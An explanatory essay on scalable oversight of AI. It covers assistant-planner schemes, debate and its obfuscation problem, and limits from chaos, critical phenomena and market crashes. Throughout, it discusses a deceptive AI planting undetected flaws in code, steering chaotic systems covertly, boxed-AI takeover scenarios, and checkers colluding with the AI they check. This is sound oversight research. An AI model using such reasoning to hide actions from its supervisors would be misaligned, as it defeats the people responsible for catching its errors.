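Christiano expects other AIs to produce it. In the simplest version he has described, a single network has two outputs. The first proposes plans, and its reward depends on how a person rates their likely consequences. The second answers questions about consequences, such as how turning on a machine will affect the room's temperature, and its reward depends on how accurate a person judges the answers to be. The person consults the second output while making both judgments. Because both outputs share a network and have access to the same results, whatever improves the first should be available to the second too.

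One critic described to Christiano a case in which the assistant can reliably judge the effects of plans one day ahead. The planner then learns to plan years ahead and proposes something that does its damage late, and the assistant and the people approve it. Christiano replied that this doesn't explain what would teach the planner to look years ahead without teaching the assistant the same thing. The critic then argued that the planner would come to rely on tools, notes and other systems outside the network, so supervisors would see less and less of the reasoning behind its plans. Christiano thought the supervisors would benefit from faster AI progress too, and the two didn't resolve the disagreement.

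Christiano himself worries that the planner may implicitly know something that the assistant doesn't use when it answers. Wentworth (2022) goes further in *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* and the discussion below it, arguing that nobody knows how to train an AI to take a question literally, look up the answer in its own picture of the world, and report it. Training rewards answers that people approve of, which may not match that picture.

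In the same discussion, Shlegeris suggested asking the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the outcome of the action it has just proposed. A capable AI that answered falsely would probably do so on purpose, so it would have to think about deceiving people, and supervisors who could examine its internal workings might detect that. Wentworth replied that the question doesn't cover effects that people would never notice but would dislike if they did. He compared supervisors to protesters who don't know which official makes the decision. Someone who does know can talk to that official and ignore the protest, without lying to the protesters.

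Wentworth's reply applies to small details. Nobody asks about one comparison sign in 40,000 lines of code unless they already suspect it. An assistant trained on the same data as the code's author may know about the sign, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge, so it would miss any mistake the author made through ignorance.

### Debate and splitting a task into steps

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs defend opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides who is right. This gives a second AI a reason to bring up a detail that nobody thought to ask about. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI that writes a large code change and another, the critic, that looks for faults. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The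 first AI responds by tracing the function on that input. The critic then says that a library called in one step doesn't behave as the trace assumes. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the company runs a different version. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the code change.

This works through *task decomposition*, which means splitting a hard question into easier ones until a person can answer them. In a calculation with a million steps, for example, the author claims that every step is correct. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about one step. The judge checks only that step. This would be close to ideal for an overseer worried about small details, because the judge would see the wrong character without having to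 read the rest of the program.

But the critic has to be able to find the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an example by Barnes from 2020. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can learn from a quick test that the number has factors, but no known method finds them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If the honest debater picks a range at random, the dishonest one divides it again, and the debate almost certainly ends at a small range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater wins.

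Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It arose unplanned in Barnes's earlier experiments, so it can occur in practice. One known remedy is to make the author write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a code change, this would mean documenting how and why every piece works, which would lose most of the effort saved.

### Betting on where the flaw is

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' alternative, the critic no longer has to find the error. The author, called the prover, splits the claim into subclaims, and the critic, now called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate.

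Suppose a liar splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 1 per cent chance of being false. Together these estimates correctly imply that the whole claim is false. Whichever subclaim the liar challenges is probably true, so the estimator was off by only one percentage point, and the liar gains almost nothing. If the liar does the same in the next round, the expected error falls to about one in ten thousand. The estimator therefore wins without finding the flaw, and the theorem shows that it can do so without using much more computation than the liar.

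This protection places a burden on honest authors, which the paper expresses as *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable ones to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. But if a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims to be true, then ρ = q, because doubt about any one of them casts doubt on the conclusion.

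A program in which any wrong line could be fatal is of the second kind. Suppose the prover again halves a million steps twenty times. Both halves must be correct in each round, so ρ = 2. The paper guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of 1/ρ²¹, or about one part in two million, when the maximum reward in a single round is 1. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that, and by the paper's bounds its work grows with the inverse square of the error. It therefore needs trillions of queries to the AIs, far more than checking the million steps one at a time. A better protocol might need fewer, but the known one saves work mainly when no single detail is decisive.

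The protocol does at least fail in the safer direction, because it rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An author who wants approval then has to restructure the work, for example by supplying enough tests that the case for the program no longer depends on any one of them. The theorem's history shows how easily careful readers can miss a flaw. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of its authors later found and corrected the error.

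### Trials of debate

Experiments have tested simpler forms of debate than this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgments from people on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Roughly half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after the debate. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered the participant's questions.

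The gain is real but leaves people only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Groups that used weighted votes did better, with 65.3 per cent accuracy. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. In panels of identical AI judges, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one.

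Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers, and five pairs of models in which the judge was weaker than the debaters. One AI proposed an answer, a second AI, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when it heard only from the proposer, and in the other two its score didn't improve. Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tested the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers.

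One independent critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This supports Shlegeris's view that better methods can reduce the resources that oversight requires. But five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, not flaws that someone had planted and tried to hide from the critic.

Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight game, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. Every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger, though debate did best when the gap in strength between overseer and AI was held equal. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AIs work together to try to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This avoids a contest in persuasion,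 but nobody can find such a point in an obfuscated argument.

### Where the views part

Both sides accept that people can't read everything. They disagree, first, about whether anyone can use a small detail to steer a sensitive system. A deceptive author needs to predict effects that its supervisors can't, which is much easier when machines copy the detail exactly than when chaos amplifies it.

They also disagree about whether checking is easier than making, which varies widely between fields. Checking a factorization by multiplying two primes is much easier than finding them, but a program can be easier to write than to check for every possible fault. Christiano's and Shlegeris's arguments require checking to remain much easier than making even when the author wants to hide something, but the experiments so far have mostly used honest mistakes.

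The remaining dispute is whether the checker can be trusted. When AI assistants and debaters read for people, those people depend on AIs whose work they can't fully check. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable checkers to make a deal with the AI they are checking. In the two pairs where debate failed, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge did much less checking of its own once a critic had spoken.

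## Chaos and critical points: can anyone steer a sensitive system?

Whether someone can steer a sensitive system with a small change depends mainly on how fast errors grow in it and whether that person gets a chance to correct them, both of which physicists can quantify.

### How far ahead anyone can predict

Take two copies of a system that start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the gap after a time t is on average about

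δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt),

for as long as the gap stays small. The growth rate λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Formally, it is the long-run value of (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ₀) for a vanishingly small starting gap. If λ is negative, the copies draw together. If it is positive, the gap doubles every (ln 2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

A forecast stays useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting δ₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the *prediction horizon*:

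T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Suppose forecast errors double every day. A forecaster who knows today's temperatures to within 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 3.2 °C can forecast five days ahead, because five doublings multiply the error by 32. With instruments a thousand times better, the starting error is 0.0001 °C and the forecast lasts 15 days. Another thousandfold improvement extends it to 25 days. Each thousandfold improvement adds about ten doubling times, however good the instruments were before. RealClimate (2008) states the same rule for a single halving of the initial error, which extends the forecast by one doubling time.

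A cleverer forecaster may measure better or make fewer calculation mistakes, but how far ahead they can predict grows only logarithmically as those errors shrink. Thinking harder doesn't reduce λ, the rate at which small errors grow, because λ is a property of the system.

### Lorenz's two results

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in a model of a fluid heated from below, which he had simplified to three equations. According to WMO's obituary, *Edward Norton Lorenz* (2008), he restarted a computer run from saved numbers with fewer digits than the originals, and the new run diverged completely from the old one.

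Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found that each peak of one variable nearly determined the next. He idealised this relation as a rule for a number M between 0 and 1, in which the next value is 2M if M is below one half and 2 − 2M if M is above it. A small error therefore doubles at every step, so the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2 per step. Sequences that start at 0.300 and 0.301 reach 0.400 and 0.368 after five steps, and 0.400 and 0.112 after nine.

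Lorenz concluded that no method could predict the sufficiently distant future of a system like this without exact knowledge of its present state. He didn't know how far ahead that was for the real atmosphere, and wrote that it could be a few days or a few centuries.

In the 1963 model, a forecaster can still forecast any future date by making the starting error small enough. Lorenz's more pessimistic 1969 result concerns fluids with motion at many scales at once, as Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*. Errors in the position and strength of a large storm double roughly every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. A smaller starting error is confined to smaller motions, where errors grow faster, so λ is no longer a fixed number.

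Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that forecasts storms seven days ahead. The model divides the air into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes removes some error, but if the errors that remain grow twice as fast, the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Halving the boxes' width ten times makes them about a thousand times narrower and extends the forecast to 13.99 days, but further halving can't extend it past 14 days.

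Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the exact equations of fluid motion have this property. Others doubt that the smallest motions matter so much in practice. *Butterfly effects*, a reply to Palmer in Physics Today, argues that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas because friction between molecules dominates at the scale of its wings. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the starting errors were strongest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that large-scale errors may often limit regional forecasts before small-scale errors have time to grow.

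### What AI weather models add

AI weather models are neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one. They forecast large-scale patterns at least as well as the best physics-based models for up to about ten days, but they don't reproduce the rapid growth of tiny differences that Lorenz's 1969 result implies for the atmosphere. Palmer describes a test by Selz and Craig, who made the starting differences between pairs of forecasts a thousand times smaller than usual. These differences grew very quickly in physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather, an AI model.

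Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models had trouble reproducing the rapid early growth. The evidence is limited because all the runs began on a single day in June 2021 and, at a scale of 400 km, three of the models started with errors near their maximum, leaving little growth to observe. Only the fourth model, NeuralGCM, clearly failed. Its forecasts began much closer together and didn't spread as expected.

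Small scales can still spoil a forecast. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing error growth to training data that leave out small and fast motions. Pangu-Weather comes in separate versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. With shorter steps, small errors began to grow fast, and the useful range of the forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Some of that fall may come from the model's own errors, since the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version and can add error at each one. But the same pattern appeared in a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, where the researchers knew the true equations. An AI model trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, had a Lyapunov exponent for them about eight times smaller than the true one, and it forecast them better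 than a model trained on the full data.

This is good evidence for part of Wentworth's view. A model that leaves out the details can be more accurate about the large pattern than one built to track them, because it learns their average effect without the errors made in tracking them.

The two-week limit is now in dispute. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used the weather that actually followed to search for the starting state that would have given GraphCast, another AI model, its best forecast. They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The changes to the starting state were about as large as ordinary errors in estimating it, yet they cut the average ten-day error by 86 per cent. In a smaller set of longer searches, some forecasting skill lasted 33 days. The researchers think the atmosphere's large-scale pattern may be predictable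 for at least that long, and that fast errors at small scales may only weakly affect it.

But a starting state that improves GraphCast's forecast is not necessarily closer to the truth. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast itself. This improved the forecasts by a similar amount. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from changes to the starting state that offset GraphCast's own errors.

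The search also resembles what an AI would have to do to steer the weather with one push. It would choose an outcome, work backwards through a model, and find the small change today that leads there. Vonich and Hakim did this successfully inside a model they could compute exactly, but most of the advantage disappeared in a second model of the same atmosphere, and the real atmosphere differs from both. They were also aiming at weather that had already happened, and they have no method yet for finding such states in real time.

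### The argument that chaos limits any planner

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies these limits to a familiar kind of story about advanced AI. In the story, an AI shut in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because the plan has to pass through something chaotic at some point, and no intelligence could predict what would happen after that.

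Its main illustration is pinball. The ball's path is unpredictable after more than a few bounces, for the same reason as in the earlier billiard example, so a superhuman player can't plan a long run of bounces any better than a person can. AI Impacts also applies the argument to brains. Where neural activity is chaotic, the exponential growth time 1/λ is typically less than a second, so even a near-perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI that rehearsed its words on such a copy would learn little about exactly how the real person would respond.

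If errors grow by a factor of e every second, a plan that depends on the exact state of a brain one minute later must start with an error about 10²⁶ times smaller than the error it can tolerate, which is far more precision than any instrument can provide.

But few plans need such precision. A person who hears a fire alarm usually leaves the building, whatever their individual neurons are doing. AI Impacts, which presents its page as a starting point for discussion, accepts that much of human behaviour is predictable in this way and that intelligence still gives some advantage where there is chaos. Its argument does rule out plans that act once, through fine details, and then wait for a long chaotic chain of events to produce one particular result.

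### Steering with small corrections

Being unable to predict a pinball's path limits a player's score only if the player can't intervene. Good players score highly without predicting long runs of bounces, by keeping the ball out of the parts of the table where its path is chaotic. They catch the ball on a flipper, hold it still, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. One critic of the pinball argument added that somebody who badly needed a high score could also open the machine and change it.

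A player can also stay in the chaotic region and correct the ball as it goes. Lorenz's simple rule shows how little correction this takes. A sequence that starts at exactly two thirds stays there, because 2 − 2 × ⅔ = ⅔, but any error doubles at each step and soon carries the sequence away.

Suppose a controller can measure M to within 0.0001 and can add a nudge of at most about 0.01 at each step. It does nothing until the sequence comes within 0.005 of two thirds, which takes about 100 steps on average. The rule will double that gap and reverse its sign at the next step, so the controller adds a nudge to cancel the result. The remaining gap is at most 0.0002, because the rule also doubles the measurement error. From then on, the controller can keep the sequence at two thirds for as long as it continues, using nudges of less than a thousandth and predicting only one step ahead each time.

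Ott, Grebogi and Yorke published the general method in 1990. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating motions, all of them unstable, and it eventually comes close to each one. They showed that small, well-timed adjustments to one of the system's settings could hold it on whichever repeating motion the controller chose. The same year, experimenters used the method to make a metal ribbon sway regularly in a magnetic field that had been making it sway chaotically.

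Sensitivity even helps a controller of this kind, because a small push can have a large effect. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers redirected a spacecraft already in space to a comet, using small engine burns and five close passes of the Moon. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun provided most of the change in its course. Steering the weather would be harder, because a spacecraft faces far fewer unpredictable disturbances that compete with the controller's small pushes.

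Fast correction can also make up for poor prediction. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is extremely unstable, and operators hold it in place with controllers that are fast but not especially sophisticated. Weather changes more slowly but is vastly larger. AI Impacts says people can partly control it, for example by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their interventions daily as new uncertainties grow.

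### What steering leaves to observe

All these methods require the controller to keep acting. In the example with Lorenz's rule, if the controller stops, the remaining gap of 0.0002 doubles at every step and reaches 0.2 after ten. Control theorists have also worked out the least information a controller needs about the system's state. For a system with one unstable direction, it is λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time, or one bit per doubling time. The controller needs more for a system with many unstable directions.

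An AI that steers a chaotic system therefore needs instruments, a steady supply of new measurements, and a way to act on them repeatedly. A log would record these measurements and actions even if nobody could explain the purpose of any single action. Overseers could also stop the steering by cutting off either the measurements or the actions, and the system would then drift from the chosen path within a few doubling times. This gives overseers an advantage they lack with the copied details discussed earlier, where an altered character in a program needs no follow-up.

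The traffic may still be hard to recognise. A program that runs a heating system makes small adjustments all day, and a few of them could serve another purpose without looking unusual. Halting also comes too late if a push has already moved the system into a lasting state.

Someone who wants only to disrupt a system doesn't need to steer it. If Lorenz was right about the atmosphere, almost any action today changes which storms occur some weeks from now. But nobody can use a single action to choose which storms those will be.

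### A magnet at its critical point

Chaos is sensitivity over time. Physicists also study systems whose distant parts depend on one another at a single moment, and the standard example is the Ising model of a magnet. Each site on a grid has a *spin* that points up or down, written as s = +1 or −1. The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a positive constant, so neighbours that agree lower the energy. Heat flips spins at random. On a large square grid at low temperature, most spins end up pointing the same way and the whole grid is magnetic. At high temperature there are only patches of agreement, and they cancel out. The boundary between the two, the *critical point*, is at a temperature of about 2.27 J/k, where k is Boltzmann's constant.

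The typical size of the patches is the *correlation length*, ξ. Above the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls off roughly as e^(−r/ξ). If ξ is 10 sites, spins 100 sites apart have a correlation of less than one in ten thousand. ξ doubles each time the gap between the temperature and its critical value halves, so it grows without bound. At the critical point, the correlation falls more slowly, as about 0.7/r^(1/4), which is 0.22 at 100 sites and 0.07 at 10,000.

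A single spin nevertheless gives poor control. If someone holds one spin up at the critical point, a spin 10,000 sites away points up about 53.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. A weak magnetic field acting on every spin does far more. On a large enough grid, a field whose energy per spin is a millionth of the thermal energy kT leaves about 70 per cent of the spins pointing up. A short summary would serve an overseer well here, because one number, the strength of the field, describes the influence that matters.

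The statistics are also simple. The powers in these formulas depend on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins, and hardly at all on the material. Physicists call this *universality*. In three dimensions, a fluid near the point where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable follows the same laws as a magnet whose spins point up or down. The density difference between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero as the 0.326th power of the distance to the critical temperature, and so does the magnet's strength. Someone who knows a few such numbers can predict how large the patches are and how they vary in size without knowing anything about the molecules.

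### One yes-or-no answer

Universality concerns averages and probabilities, so the answer to a question about one particular grid can still depend on details that these summaries leave out.

Imagine a large diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, like a Hex board, with each cell coloured black or white by a fair coin toss. If no connected path of black cells joins the left side to the right, a white path must join the top to the bottom. The two colours are equally likely to succeed, so the probability of a black crossing is exactly one half. This is an example of critical *percolation*. On a very large board, a black crossing almost never occurs with any fixed share of black cells below one half, and almost always occurs with any fixed share above it.

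Now suppose we toss the coin again for a small share of the cells, chosen at random. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm proved in 1999 that crossings of this kind are *noise sensitive*, which means that for any fixed share, however small, the correlation between the old answer and the new one goes to zero as the board grows. On a large enough board, somebody who knows a random 99 per cent of the cells can hardly do better than guess whether there is a crossing.

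The same disturbance to the same board has less effect on which colour has more cells. If someone re-tosses one per cent of the cells, the majority stays the same about 95 per cent of the time, however large the board is. Like the vote described earlier, the majority can usually be judged from incomplete information, whereas a crossing depends on whether a few narrow gaps are open.

Garban, Pete and Schramm later worked out that on a board n cells wide, the old answer starts to lose its value for predicting the new one when the re-tossed share reaches roughly n^(−3/4). For a board 10,000 cells wide, which has 100 million cells, that is about one cell in a thousand. They also showed, in effect, that on average only about n^(3/4) cells, or roughly 1,000 of the 100 million, could each change the answer if changed alone.

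Someone who lacks a small part of the board therefore can't tell which cells are decisive, so they can't steer the outcome by changing a single cell. With the whole board, they could find a decisive cell and change it, without needing fast corrections or continuous measurements afterwards. The reassuring point about chaos doesn't apply to someone with the whole board, and a program's author is in that position.

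An overseer who has the whole board can use a simple program to check whether a path of black cells joins the left edge to the right. The program starts at the left edge and follows every connected black cell, visiting each cell no more than once, so it needs little computation. A summary such as "half the cells are black" doesn't give enough information to determine the answer.

Weather forecasters have learned to work with summaries that give accurate statistics but don't predict the individual case. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and report how many of them predict rain. According to the WMO obituary, the spread of likely paths is predictable even though a single path isn't. Palmer describes relief agencies that send food and medicine ahead of a storm once its probability passes a level they set in advance. The agencies will sometimes be wrong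 about a particular storm but still do better over many storms.

That approach works only if nobody deliberately chose the outcome, such as a particular storm. If a board is coloured by coin flips, "half the cells are black, and half of all such boards have a crossing" describes it accurately. That description remains true if someone changes one decisive cell to get the crossing they want, but the 50 per cent figure no longer helps predict whether that board has a crossing.

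## Markets: small orders, large moves and trading halts

Unlike a weather forecast, a market forecast can change what it predicts. If enough people believe that share prices will rise on Friday, they buy on Thursday, so prices rise then and there is nothing left to gain on Friday. For this reason AI Impacts suggests treating markets as *anti-inductive*, meaning that a pattern becomes less reliable once people notice and trade on it.

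In 2016, McLean and Pontiff studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of share returns. After publication, the average profit from trading on them was 58 per cent lower than in the papers' own data. It was already 26 per cent lower between the end of the data and publication, when few traders could have read the paper, so some of the patterns had probably been luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the rest of the fall to traders who had learned of the patterns. The size of price moves is easier to predict than their direction, because turbulent days tend to cluster.

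Nobody has shown that markets are chaotic in the strict sense. People who call a market chaotic usually mean only that prices are volatile. To measure how fast small differences grow, a researcher needs two nearly identical states to compare. A market never returns to quite the same state, and two similar days may diverge only because the news was different. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists ran statistical tests for hidden order in share prices. They found that one day's return isn't independent of the last, but Hsieh (1991) traced this mainly to changing volatility and found no good evidence of chaos. AI Impacts thinks some chaos is likely, given how many people interact in a market, but hard to prove.

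Markets can amplify an order's effect because other traders react to it. The degree of amplification depends on *liquidity*, the number of people willing to trade near the current price.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss. The fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Two American regulators investigated. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now.

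Their joint report begins with traders who were already nervous about the European economy. By mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart*. At 2.32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion in total. The program was designed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

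That rule works well when volume is high because many people want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells about 900 in the next minute. If volume then rises to 40,000 because fast traders are reselling to one another, the program sells 3,600, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

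High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, first accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2.41 and 2.44 pm. In one 14-second stretch soon afterwards, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, according to the joint report. The whole of the original sale took about 20 minutes. It would have taken more than two hours at the average volume of the three previous days, which was 2.4 million contracts a day according to *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records.

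The E-Mini fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Individual shares took longer to recover, and some traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60 per cent above or below those of moments earlier.

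Before the sale, a supervisor's summary might have read "sell 75,000 E-Minis to protect the fund against a fall, at 9 per cent of volume". It would have been accurate, and the order wouldn't have looked alarming, since it came to about 1.5 per cent of the contracts traded that day. Reading the program line by line wouldn't have revealed a bug, because the program did what its designers intended. The danger came from using the 9 per cent rule in a market short of buyers, and it became visible only when the price fell sharply, about nine minutes after the sale began. An instruction to stop selling if the price dropped too far would have limited the program's part in the crash, even if nobody had foreseen the crash.

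People in the industry soon disputed the official account. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that its description of fast traders passing contracts around didn't convince everyone, and Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with spoofing (placing orders one intends to cancel) on 6 May and other days. He pleaded guilty the following year. The joint report had not mentioned him. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin later reconstructed the day from detailed records and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the state of the market and the large sale were together enough to explain it. Regulators and academics argued for years over the cause with every order in front of them, so a supervisor had little chance of predicting the crash from a description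 of one order.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The loss at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had a much clearer cause. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to one server that a technician missed.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

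In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. On 1 August, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no working counter, the eighth server kept sending orders that had already been filled.

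It processed 212 customer orders that way. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It was left holding $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, had sold $3.15 billion of others it didn't own, and lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

A summary beforehand would naturally have been "new code installed", which was true of seven of the eight servers. A second technician could have found the missing installation without understanding the code, and so could a short script that compared the files on all eight servers. The first visible sign came at about 8.01 am, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, when Knight's systems began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails that morning, but Knight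 hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw large positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where these came from because the account collected positions from several sources. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's engineers then guessed wrong about the cause and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those too. Staff could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no procedure for disconnecting the router while they investigated.

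### Limits, bands and halts

The account where the positions built up had a limit of $2 million, but nothing in Knight's systems enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at an even rate, the total passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic block at that point would have kept Knight's losses very small, and would have worked without any information about Power Peg, flags or the eighth server.

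A *pre-trade limit* of this kind rejects an order before it reaches the market. In 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits, look like duplicates or have an unreasonable price or size. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the SEC found that they didn't, and Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's (2013) first case under the rule. Knight had a cap on prices, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The router also didn't check outgoing orders against incoming ones.

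In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered the figure in the wrong field and created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators who later fined the bank, its controls automatically blocked $255 billion of this. Stopping the rest depended on the trader reading a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed it, and a program sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

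Exchanges apply a second barrier, called *price bands*. American exchanges introduced the present system in 2013, partly in response to the 2010 crash. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This rules out another sudden trade at a penny, but it doesn't prevent a slower fall, because the band moves down with the average.

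A *market-wide halt* stops all trading in shares. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading until the next day. The 2010 rules required a fall of at least 10 per cent in the Dow. The Dow fell by about 9 per cent, so the only halt that helped was the five-second pause in the futures market.

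The evidence that halts calm markets is encouraging but limited, because nobody can rerun the same day without one. The price turned very soon after the 2010 pause, which suggests that the pause helped. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the 7 per cent rule stopped American trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and found no sign that traders had rushed to sell before them. On one of those days the index still closed 12 per cent down. A halt gives people time to check their systems and find buyers, but it doesn't raise the value of the shares.

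Badly designed halts can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and closed it for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. With the two thresholds so close together, traders had reason to sell before the second one closed the market. On 7 January, trading resumed after the first halt and reached the second threshold within a couple of minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. Halts in single shares also have drawbacks. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, partly because traders couldn't get reliable prices for those shares.

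### AI traders

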